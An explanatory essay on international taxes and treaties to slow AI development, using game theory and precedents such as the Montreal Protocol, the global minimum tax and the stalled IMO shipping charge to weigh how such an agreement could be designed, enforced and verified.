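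A Canadian or European tax on AI would run the same risk of retaliation, since many of the leading developers are American. A US tax would fall mostly on US companies, so foreign governments would have little reason to retaliate. But the United States also has the largest lead to lose by taxing its developers.

### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to tax AI. If both tax it, AI arrives at a safer pace and each government gets a payoff of 0. If neither does, both suffer harm from AI and get −2. If only one does, it gets −5 because it loses industry to the other and still suffers some of the harm. The other gains that industry and gets 3.

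| | B taxes | B does not tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A taxes | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 3 |
| A does not tax | A: 3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B taxes, A gets 0 by taxing and 3 by not taxing. If B does not tax, A gets −5 by taxing and −2 by not taxing. The same is true for B, so each does better without the tax whatever the other does. Neither taxes, and both get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both taxed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. American states are in a similar position when they offer tax breaks to data centres. Jensen and colleagues warn that countries may also regulate AI too little because each wants to outcompete the others.

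The result depends on the payoffs, and some of them may be wrong for AI. The −5 applies only if a country loses a lot by acting alone. A country with most of the world's computing and little leakage might get −1 instead, because its own cut would noticeably reduce the harm. If A is such a country and B is not, A will tax even though B does not, since −1 is better than −2. B will then benefit without taxing, which is called free-riding. A country may also tax alone if the harm is local. For example, a government that wants to protect its own call-centre workers may find a tax on domestic customers worthwhile whatever other countries do.

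The payoff of 3 assumes that a country gains by going ahead while the other holds back. President Trump expressed this belief when he said "Whoever wins SI, wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). But if both governments thought the winner was likely to lose control of its own system, going ahead alone might be worth −1 to each. Each would then want to tax as long as the other did, since 0 is better than −1, but would still refuse to be the only one, since −5 is worse than −2. It would therefore be stable for both to tax or for neither to. The governments would have to reassure each other that they would tax, but they would have no reason to cheat.

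The game also assumes that the governments choose once. Suppose they choose again every year, and each will tax as long as the other does but will stop for good if the other stops. A government that drops its tax gains 3 this year and then gets −2 in every later year, when it could have had 0. Let w be the weight that it gives to next year's results compared with this year's. Dropping the tax is a mistake if

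3 − 2w / (1 − w) < 0

which is true when w is greater than 0.6. A government that gives next year's results 80 per cent of the weight of this year's would keep the tax, and one that cares only about the coming election might not.

Repetition helps less if a single year's lead could settle the race, because the government that held back might have no later chance to respond. Each government also has to find out whether the other is still collecting the tax. If detecting cheating took three years, a government that cheated would gain 3 in each of those years, and w would have to be above about 0.84 to deter it.

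## What an international agreement would have to contain

In the game between two governments, neither taxed AI, because a country that stayed out while the other taxed got 3 instead of the 0 it would get by taxing too. Suppose an agreement charges a country 4 for staying out alone. Its payoff falls from 3 to −1, so it now does better by joining if the other joins. But if the other stays out, joining still gives it −5, while staying out gives it −2. Each government will therefore tax only if it expects the other to.

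A minimum-participation clause deals with this by ensuring that nobody owes the tax until enough countries have ratified the agreement, which here means both.

| Payoff to A | Both join | Only A joins | Only B joins | Neither joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 0 | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| Charge of 4 on an outsider | 0 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge of 4, and both must ratify | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

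In the last row, A can't lose by ratifying. The clause alone would give both governments enough reason to ratify. But without the charge, A could then gain 3 by dropping the tax the next year while B was still collecting it.

The case for an agreement is strongest for taxes on development, because a government that only wants to protect its own workers can tax domestic customers by itself.

### Who has to join

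No court or police force can make a country keep a treaty, so each member has to be better off staying in than leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that meet this condition and finds that they achieve little when many countries share the problem.

Suppose ten equal countries can each hold back AI by some number of units, and each unit is worth $1 billion to every country. Holding back x units costs a country x²/2 billion dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone stops at one unit. If all ten cooperate, each holds back ten units and gains $100 billion at a cost of $50 billion, which leaves $50 billion. If one country then leaves, it goes back to one unit and the other nine cut back to nine units each. The country that left gains $82 billion from the combined 82 units at a cost of $0.5 billion,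 which leaves it with $81.5 billion.

The other nine face the same temptation. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies a similar model to carbon emissions and finds that, without outside penalties, only groups of two or three countries hold together. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that, depending on the problem, even three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation, or as many as 200 can manage it.

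A treaty to slow AI development could start with fewer members than a carbon treaty. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two countries could begin it alone. A treaty to slow the spread of AI through the world's offices would need far more members, and larger treaties tend to impose weaker obligations. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the plant protection convention, with 81 signatories, as weaker than the regional agreements on the same subject.

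An AI treaty should probably take effect once the countries that have joined hold a set share of the world's computing, rather than once a set number of countries have joined. Suppose one country has 60 per cent of the computing, a second has 20 per cent, and four others have 5 per cent each. If the threshold is 85 per cent, the treaty can't take effect without both of the large countries, but three of the small ones could stay out without blocking it. A threshold of 100 per cent would let any one of the six block it.

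Smaller powers might go ahead without the United States and China. *Position* predicts that these two countries would use their economic power against other countries' token taxes, and suggests that a regional group would be harder to pressure than a single country. Such a group could tax what its own residents buy, but it would have little influence over AI training in California or Beijing.

### One price or many quotas

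Each member could promise its own limit on AI computing, or all of them could promise the same minimum tax. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) uses a game to argue for a common promise. Ten players have $10 each and can pledge any part of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar pledged returns 20 cents to every player. A selfish player pledges nothing, because he would lose 80 cents on each dollar.

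The referee then changes one rule so that everyone contributes only as much as the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 pays it only if all the others pledge $10 too, and he then ends up with $20. He keeps his $10 if anyone else pledges nothing. The same selfish players should therefore pledge everything.

Unlike countries, the players in this game are all alike. If one player got back only 5 cents from each dollar, he would lose by contributing even if everyone else contributed. He would pledge nothing, and the rule would then reduce everyone else's contribution to nothing. Cramton and his co-authors instead propose that a real treaty use a vote in which a large majority sets a carbon price for the countries willing to take part.

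Martin Weitzman thought that caps were often safer than taxes within a country, but he favoured a common price between countries because of how they would bargain. A country that wins a looser quota for itself gives up nothing in return, whereas a country that argues for a lower common price also gets less restraint from everyone else. *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman, 2014) calls this a "countervailing force" against free-riding.

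A common price also lets each country choose its own method, such as a tax or tradable permits, and charge more than the minimum. But Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, two of the contributors to *Global Carbon Pricing*, prefer tradable permits to a minimum price because they think permits are easier to monitor.

The bargaining argument doesn't rule out every cap. A ceiling on the size of a single training run can be the same for every country, so a country that argued for a higher ceiling would be arguing to raise it for its rivals too. The two governments that fear a catastrophe most could agree on such a ceiling and a minimum tax on smaller runs.

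Voting on the rate would be harder for AI than for carbon. In Nordhaus's model, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm, China would prefer a price of $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. A country with no AI developers might vote for a ruinous AI tax because its own companies would pay little of it. The United States would not stay in a treaty that let such countries outvote it, so votes would have to reflect how much computing each member has.

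### Whether dearer computing makes a race safer

An agreement could raise the price of computing for every developer at once, which is the main case in the model by Jensen and colleagues. If a developer uses an amount X_p of computing on performance and X_s on safety, its performance, p, and safety, s, are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

where A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β how much safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ how much harder a better system is to make safe. Safety is the odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If one has a performance of 3 and its only rival has 1, the first wins three times out of four. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

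If both developers halve all their computing, each one's safety changes by a factor of 2^(θβ − α), so it rises only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of causing no disaster. The chance that neither causes one is then 64 per cent. Halving the computing raises that to 72 per cent if θ is 2 and lowers it to 59 per cent if θ is 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably more likely than a weak one, which favours a tax. The evidence is thin, and they acknowledge that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does.

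A treaty could avoid the problem by taxing only the computing that makes systems more capable. Using less of that computing makes a system safer whenever θ is positive, provided the developer doesn't also cut its safety work. But the same chips are used for both capability and safety work, so inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart.

In the model, developers can also pay different prices for computing. If one developer gets it cheaply enough, its rivals can't compete, so that developer can be careful. The chance of a disaster can then become as small as anyone likes. This is an argument for a joint international project with cheap computing and heavy taxes on everyone else. The argument depends on the prize being fixed. If the project's leaders wanted a more capable system for its own sake, they might hurry even without rivals.

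A treaty that gave responsible countries slightly cheaper chips could make the race more dangerous. If a developer that fears disasters more than its rival does gets a small discount, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added risk.

Jensen and colleagues tested these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them mathematically. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, although in practice a heavy tax would probably drive out the weakest.

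### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each member has a reason to impose the tariff, because a small tariff benefits the country that charges it by lowering the price foreign sellers receive.

He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside, since it would escape the other members' tariffs and could charge its own on countries outside.

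Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, nobody joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, everyone joined with a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, some stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. An ambitious club is much harder to sustain than a modest one because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. In some simulations, a club that aimed for $100 achieved a lower average global carbon price than one that aimed for $50.

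These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but he warns that the scheme could damage the world trading system. The United States and China would probably both resist such tariffs, as the United States resisted Canada's digital services tax.

Tariffs of this size may also be too small to work for AI. A country that exports $500 billion a year to members would face $25 billion in annual duties at 5 per cent, about a ninth of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would pay that. Nordhaus's model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he suggests could make a coalition unstable if several countries joined and left together.

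Refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders would be a better penalty, because it would slow the activity that worries the members. While chips are scarce, it would also cost the sellers little.

### Charges at the border

A border adjustment is meant to stop untaxed foreign firms from undercutting taxed ones at home. Suppose an Indian accounting firm charges an American client $100 for work that uses $20 worth of AI, and the American tax on AI is 20 per cent. The United States could charge $4 on the import. If India had a 5 per cent tax on AI, the United States would charge only the difference, or $3. An American firm that sold the same work to a client in India would get a rebate.

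With both the charge and the rebate, the tax falls on what Americans buy, wherever firms produce it. India would also have some reason to impose its own AI tax, because it could then collect the money that now goes to Washington.

But the invoice shows only the $100. The Indian firm can claim that people did all the work, and American officials have no way to check. If they assumed that all bookkeeping contains an average amount of AI, the charge would also fall on firms that still employed bookkeepers, the people it was meant to help. The export rebate is also a problem because it exempts American exporters from the tax, so the tax doesn't slow their layoffs.

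The adjustment would also miss AI that never crosses a border, such as a model that a laboratory trains for its own research. Nordhaus makes the same objection to carbon duties, noting that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so foreign duties would have little effect on its coal power stations.

### Payments to reluctant members

A country that gains 3 by staying out and 0 by joining will join if the others pay it more than 3. Penalties for staying out reduce the payment needed. If outsiders are charged 2, staying out is worth 1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

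Nordhaus warns that payments can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and take 100 each. Two of them can then propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can offer one of those two 120 to change sides, and the bargaining can continue without end. He would excuse very poor countries from the rules but otherwise allow no payments.

Cramton and colleagues would keep payments but tie them to the agreed price through a fund. The higher the carbon price, the more the fund pays to poor countries, which then have a reason to vote for a high price. A fixed formula also leaves less to quarrel about. In an AI treaty, the obvious recipients would be countries with plenty of electricity that might otherwise invite developers to build there. Members could compensate them with access to AI for hospitals and schools. Members would have to avoid rewarding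 governments that announced large data centres just to be compensated for cancelling them.

### Who keeps the revenue

Advocates of a common carbon price would let each country keep the revenue it collects. They argue that a government is more willing to join if it never has to send money to a rival, as it might under international permit trading.

For AI, the tax base determines which country collects the revenue. If the tax falls on chips as they leave the factory, much of the money goes to Taiwan. If it falls on imports, the money goes to the countries that build data centres. *Position* would tax tokens where the customer is, so that countries with no developers of their own get a share.

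Letting countries keep the tax revenue makes it easy for them to cheat. Suppose a company pays $20,000 in tax on each chip and its government gives it $20,000 back through cheap land, a research contract or a lower electricity bill. Neither the company's costs nor the government's budget has changed, yet inspectors see the tax paid in full. Ian Parry, in a chapter of *Global Carbon Pricing*, raises a similar difficulty with minimum carbon prices, which have to account for changes in a country's other energy taxes and subsidies.

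If the revenue went into an international fund, a government that wanted to give a $20,000 refund would have to take the money from its own budget. That would discourage refunds, but it would also discourage governments from joining. A compromise would be to pool enough revenue to pay for inspections and require members to report all support for AI companies, from tax breaks to government shareholdings. Members could check these reports against the companies' accounts, but they could not do this for a secret programme, whose accounts they would not see.

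Taxing an AI laboratory can't slow it down if the government that collects the tax also runs the laboratory, because the money only moves from one part of the state to another. A treaty would therefore need a cap for government projects, including military ones.

### A shared base and a rate that can change

Members have to tax the same thing, or each will choose a definition that spares its own companies. Tokens are a poor basis for a treaty because the count varies with the language and the software.

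Computing power is easier to define, but a chip can do several times as many operations per second with low-precision numbers as with high-precision ones, so the treaty would have to specify which precision to count. The tax should also be a fixed sum per unit of computing power. Under a percentage tax, a state-owned chip maker could cut the tax by 90% by selling to a state-owned developer at a tenth of the normal price.

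A fixed-sum tax becomes a larger share of the cost of computing as computing gets cheaper, but members would probably still have to raise it every year to slow growth by much. Governments could hardly negotiate each increase separately. The treaty could instead schedule an increase for every January, to take effect unless two thirds of the votes are against it. If each increase needed two thirds of the votes in favour, just over a third could freeze the tax.

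### What inspectors could check

The charge on outsiders deters cheating only if the other members can find out. A member that secretly stops taxing gains 3 if nobody notices and loses 1 if the others catch it and impose the charge of 4. Cheating therefore loses on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 75 per cent. With a charge of 12, the chance only has to be above 25 per cent. So members that can't inspect one another well need heavier penalties.

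Chip sales are probably the best place to start, with an international register like the one *Position* suggests. If a country registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Electricity use provides a second check. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment for a site of that size, but not what the chips are computing. A government could also hide a smaller site next to a factory that uses a lot of power.

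Cloud providers' accounts would show who rented computing and for how long, but auditors would need to work inside the companies to find out whether it was used for training or for serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that such auditors would be enough for American rules, but that rules between countries would also need equipment, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. A government might tamper with the hardware in its own data centres, which a company is unlikely to do. The two sides would also have to agree on the auditors.

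Until such equipment exists, a hurried agreement might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips, because nothing else would be easy enough to verify. With preparation, engineers could modify data centres to serve customers but not train new models. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to begin this work before they have a treaty.

### What inspectors would miss

Inspectors cannot count improvements in training methods. Suppose a treaty kept every developer's computing constant while methods became three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. Inspectors might notice by testing the models, if developers let them test the ones they don't release. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of an agreement, countries publish all their AI research, which would make secret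 progress easier to spot and less profitable, but would also give the same methods to everyone outside the agreement for free.

The AI Futures Project calls unmonitored computing "dark compute". Some of it would be in countries outside the treaty, and some would consist of chips that members bought earlier and never declared. A register that began in 2028 would miss chips stockpiled in 2027, so the project recommends limiting dark compute now.

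If the agreement collapsed, even honest members could be dangerous, because they could suddenly train AI on all the chips that the treaty had kept out of AI development. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard against this risk. A tax leaves a smaller stockpile than a ban, because companies buy fewer chips. But chips that serve customers can quickly be switched to training. Modifying data centres to prevent this would give the other side some warning.

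### Using the chip supply chain

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells commercially, and nearly all the fast memory the chips need comes from three companies in South Korea and the United States. Under an agreement, the governments of these countries could count chips at the factory, tax them there and refuse to supply countries that didn't join. A country that wanted to escape the tax would have to build its own supply chain, which would take far longer than building a data centre.

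Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China claims it. Its factories might have to take part through a separate arrangement with the United States.

China also makes its own AI chips, using older machines. These chips are less efficient, but a government that cares more about capability than cost can use more of them. If China joined the agreement, inspectors would need access to its factories as well as TSMC's. If it stayed out, refusing to sell it chips would slow it for some years, but would also give it a stronger reason to finish building an industry that no foreign government could tax.

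## What earlier agreements achieved

Governments have tried several times to set taxes or limits that apply across borders. Two of those efforts ended the use of a dangerous chemical almost everywhere. A minimum tax on company profits is in force, but with a large exemption for American companies. The European Union's charge on carbon-heavy imports started only in 2026. A charge on emissions from ships has not started, because the United States and its allies have twice delayed it.

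### White phosphorus matches

In the nineteenth century, the cheapest matches had white phosphorus heads and would light on any rough surface. The fumes caused phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed the jawbones of the people who made the matches. Swedish factories were already making a safer match by putting harmless red phosphorus on the side of the box, and in 1898 French chemists found a compound, phosphorus sesquisulfide, that made a safe match that would light on any surface. But these matches cost slightly more, so banning white phosphorus in only one country put that country's factories at a disadvantage.

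On 26 September 1906, seven European countries, including Germany, France and Italy, signed a convention in Bern that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. It took effect on 1 January 1912. The import ban protected members' factories from cheaper foreign matches, and outsiders who kept making them could no longer sell them in member countries. A 1905 draft would have taken effect only if Japan, a large exporter, accepted it. The governments dropped that condition, which was fortunate, because Japan did not ban the matches until around 1920.

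The United States did not sign. Many American lawyers thought that Congress could not ban a product made and sold within one state, but Congress did have the power to tax. In 1904 the Supreme Court had upheld the 10-cent tax on yellow margarine, even though it was plainly meant to discourage the product. So in April 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at 2 cents per hundred, starting in July 1913. It also banned imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914.

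If a hundred matches sold for a cent, the tax tripled the price. American factories stopped making them, and the tax raised almost nothing. Demand collapsed because buyers did not care which chemical lit the match and could buy safe matches for slightly more than the untaxed price.

The tax might instead have created a monopoly, because the Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on the French compound. Under public pressure, some of it from President Taft, Diamond gave up the patent in January 1911, so its rivals could switch to the compound too. Enforcement was simple because the country had only about sixteen match factories. The law made them register and put a tax stamp on every packet.

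### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. To take effect, the treaty needed at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use. It took effect in January 1989.

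Members of the Montreal Protocol at first promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved and the evidence of damage grew, they tightened the schedule twice. Rich countries agreed to stop production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later restricted other trade with them, including in products such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to export refrigerators therefore had a good reason to join. In 1990, rich members also set up a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs of complying and has spent more than $4 billion. China and India joined the protocol after its members had agreed to create the fund. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

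The members have cut their use of the chemicals covered by the original treaty and its early amendments by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The United States also taxed these chemicals. From January 1990 it charged $1.37 per pound of the most common CFCs, which was more than the chemicals cost. The rate rose to $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995. The tax on other chemicals depended on how much ozone each one destroyed.

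The effect of this tax is hard to separate from the effect of the caps, because American producers also needed permits for everything they made. Suppose a chemical costs 80 cents a pound to make, and the cap makes it so scarce that buyers will pay $1.50. Whoever holds the permits gains the extra 70 cents. A tax of 50 cents would take part of that gain without changing the price or the amount used. A tax of $1.37 would raise the price to at least $2.17, and buyers would want less than the cap allowed. So the tax reduces use further only if it pushes use below the cap.

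American CFC use fell below the cap in the early 1990s, which suggests the tax had some effect. But companies were also preparing for the end of production, and electronics firms had found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, some of which were cheaper. Most other rich countries had no comparable tax and stopped production at about the same time. The tax probably brought some of the American reduction forward by a few years, and the caps would have ended production without it.

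The high price also encouraged smuggling. Some developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities into Miami, avoiding both the cap and the tax.

The American tax had a border adjustment that dealt with a problem like that of the Indian accountant whose invoice does not show how much AI she used. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs contains none by the time it reaches customs. The Treasury therefore published a list of products with the amount of each chemical that the usual manufacturing method required, and taxed imports on that basis unless the importer could show a different amount. This worked because most factories made a given product in much the same way, whereas accounting firms differ far more in how much AI they use.

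CFCs were unusually easy for inspectors to monitor because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although production was supposed to have ended. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again after China cracked down on illegal producers.

The United States, the largest producer, also had good reason to want the treaty. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years but changed its position in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

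### The 15 per cent minimum tax

More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinational companies (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Each country puts it into its own law, and the rules are designed so that a country gains little by refusing.

Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. The company pays $5 million there, $10 million less than the minimum. (The real rules exempt some profit, depending on how many staff and buildings the company has there.) Three sets of governments can collect the missing $10 million, in this order:

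1. The low-tax country itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. The country where the parent company is based.
3. Other countries where the group operates, which share the money among themselves.

The company pays $15 million in every case. A tax haven that stays out no longer saves the company any tax, and it lets another government collect $10 million. Countries can enforce the agreement without voting on a penalty or starting a trade war.

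Several low-tax countries responded as the designers had hoped. Ireland, whose normal rate is 12.5 per cent, introduced a top-up tax for large groups in 2024. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 per cent in 2025. It will take several more years of tax returns to establish how much money the rules raise overall and how much less profit companies now move to tax havens.

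The US government helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never adopted it. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the idea after the other large rich economies agreed to an exemption, and in January 2026 nearly 150 countries accepted the terms. Groups with an American parent are now exempt from top-up taxes in the second and third steps, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes.

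Ireland can still charge its own top-up tax on what an American company earns there. IPS Journal's *It's time to settle up* therefore goes too far in concluding that the reform is largely ineffective, because 15 per cent is too low and the big American technology firms are exempt. But in a country without its own top-up tax, an American company can once again keep lightly taxed profits without another country collecting the difference under these rules. This gives the country a reason not to introduce one.

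The same method could limit leakage from a tax on AI development. Suppose members agreed on a minimum tax of 20 per cent on research computing, and a developer bought $1 billion of computing in a country that charged 5 per cent. The developer would pay $50 million there and another $150 million to its home government, so it would save no tax by moving the data centre. Since the leading developers have their headquarters in only a few countries, fewer governments would have to take part than in the minimum tax on profits. If the United States refused to apply the tax, it would fail for American developers unless other countries could collect it from their local branches, a step that the US government had removed for the tax on profits.

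### The European carbon border charge

Factories in the EU need permits for their carbon emissions. Since 1 January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon released in making them. They pay it by buying certificates, whose price follows that of the EU's own permits. Importers will buy the first certificates in February 2027, to cover their 2026 imports.

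If a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and a permit costs €75 per tonne, the full charge is €150. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €15 per tonne in its own country, the charge falls to €120. At first the importer pays only a small part of the full charge, because European steelmakers still receive most of their permits free. For steel as clean as the EU's benchmark, the share in 2026 is 2.5 per cent, or €3.75 of the €150, and it will rise to 100 per cent by 2034. The charge is still too small and too new for anyone to have measured much effect on emissions.

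The European border charge began to influence other governments before it took effect. Each euro that Turkish steelmakers pay in carbon price at home reduces what they owe at the European border by a euro. In July 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provides for a carbon market. Britain plans its own border charge, similar to the EU's, from January 2027. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India has been building a carbon market. The European charge is a likely cause of Turkey's law, because Turkey sells much of its steel to the EU. It explains less of China's extension, which officials had planned for years.

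Many exporters object. India says the charge is unfair to poorer countries, which have done less to cause climate change and have less money to clean up their factories. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025. The United States also pressed for concessions, and in August 2025 the EU promised to seek more flexibility in applying the charge.

The charge went ahead despite these objections because the EU needed nobody else's consent, and few exporters can afford to abandon its market. The EU also made the charge easier to administer by exempting anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of the main goods a year. It expects the exemption to spare about 90 per cent of importers, while the charge still covers about 99 per cent of the emissions.

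### The charge on ships

Ships are a good target for an international charge because, if only one country taxes a ship, its owner can register it under another flag. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a plan for such a charge in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) says the plan would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which cause over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions.

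The plan sets two limits on emissions per unit of energy, one strict and one looser, and tightens both over time. In the first years a ship's owner would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne beyond the looser one. If a ship emitted 2,000 tonnes between the limits and 1,000 tonnes beyond the looser one in a year, its owner would pay $200,000 plus $380,000, or $580,000. The money would go to a fund, part of which would help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

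After approving the plan, the governments still had to adopt it formally by a two-thirds majority, and they met again in October 2025 for that purpose. The United States threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the meeting for a year.

American opposition then hardened, and in March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the plan, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), which also lists Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the opponents. The plan survived a meeting that spring. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) describes two blocs of similar size, one led by supporters such as the EU and Britain and the other wanting to reopen the negotiations. The US State Department called the plan a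 global carbon tax and asked for alternatives, with the support of Liberia and Panama. Their support matters because so many of the world's ships fly their flags.

World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the governments put off adoption for a second time, even though most countries supported the core of the plan. They agreed to continue from a weaker text, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), which begins with one limit instead of two and leaves the numbers for later. It would also let shipowners who break the limit invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. Those investments might earn a return, so an owner could profit from breaking the limit.

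The rules would now start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply by 2030. Talks resume in April 2027. The original plan could technically still be adopted, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks this looks increasingly unlikely.

Even much of the shipping industry wanted an agreement. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to settle on a workable global system, since the alternative is different rules in each region. But the United States was threatening governments that supported the plan, and the plan had no penalty for opposing it. Nordhaus's climate club assumes that outsiders will not retaliate, but the United States, the largest outsider, retaliated before the charge existed.

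### What the successes had in common

| Case | Substitute | Who has to be watched | Ease of inspection | Position of the United States | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White phosphorus matches | Good, slightly dearer | Match factories, about 16 in the US | Easy | Stayed out, but taxed them itself | Manufacture ended |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Good after a few years | A small number of chemical companies | Fairly easy, with help from air samples | Strongly in favour | About 99 per cent gone |
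| Minimum tax on profits | Not needed | Thousands of large groups | Moderate, from company accounts | Won an exemption | In force, with a gap |
| Carbon border charge | Clean steel exists but is expensive | Thousands of factories | Moderate | Asked for concessions | In force at a very low rate |
| Charge on ships | Clean fuels are scarce and expensive | Tens of thousands of ships | Fairly easy, from fuel records | Threatened its supporters | Not adopted |

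Five cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, especially since they tend to occur together. Still, the shipping charge shows that easy inspection is not enough to bring an agreement into force. A port official can check a ship's fuel records more easily than a tax office can check a multinational company's profits, yet the minimum tax is in force and the shipping charge is not.

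The position of the United States matters more, but it depends partly on whether American companies have substitutes to sell. DuPont had little to lose from a ban on CFCs once it could sell something else to the same customers. American oil producers have no replacement to sell to shipowners. Governments also asked much more of shipowners than of match manufacturers, since clean fuel can cost several times as much as oil.

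The effect of a strong state's opposition depends on the kind of agreement. The carbon border charge survived because the EU could impose it alone, and the minimum tax survived because the other countries could exempt American companies and keep the tax. The shipping charge was more vulnerable because it needed a vote among governments that the United States could threaten one by one.

### How AI compares

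AI compares worst with the earlier cases on the availability of substitutes. A call centre can use people instead of AI, but people cost more, and it bought AI to save money. There may be no substitute for developing more capable systems. Householders only wanted a flame, so a match without white phosphorus could meet their need, but a developer that wants the most capable model wants the capability that worries its critics. The nearest equivalent to a safe match would be a system that is very good at a particular job, such as drug discovery, and unable to do anything dangerous. If such systems earned most of the money, developers would lose less from a tax on other systems.

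This also limits the comparison between DuPont and the AI executives who want to slow down. DuPont could expect to sell the new chemicals, but Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei supports speed limits, would have no replacement product to sell while the limits lasted. Anthropic's support depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and on whether its rivals would have to slow down too.

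AI compares best on the number of producers. Fewer companies make advanced chips than made CFCs, and only a few can train the most capable models. But China is trying to make its own advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build up their own industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If so, governments have some years to use the existing supply chain. Monitoring AI's spread through ordinary businesses would be harder because there are millions of users.

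Inspection falls somewhere between the two. Officials can count chips as the Americans counted matches, but they could not detect a developer secretly using its customers' chips for training from a weather station on the other side of the world, as they could the rise in CFC-11. A treaty on AI would need people or equipment inside the data centres, which none of the five cases required.

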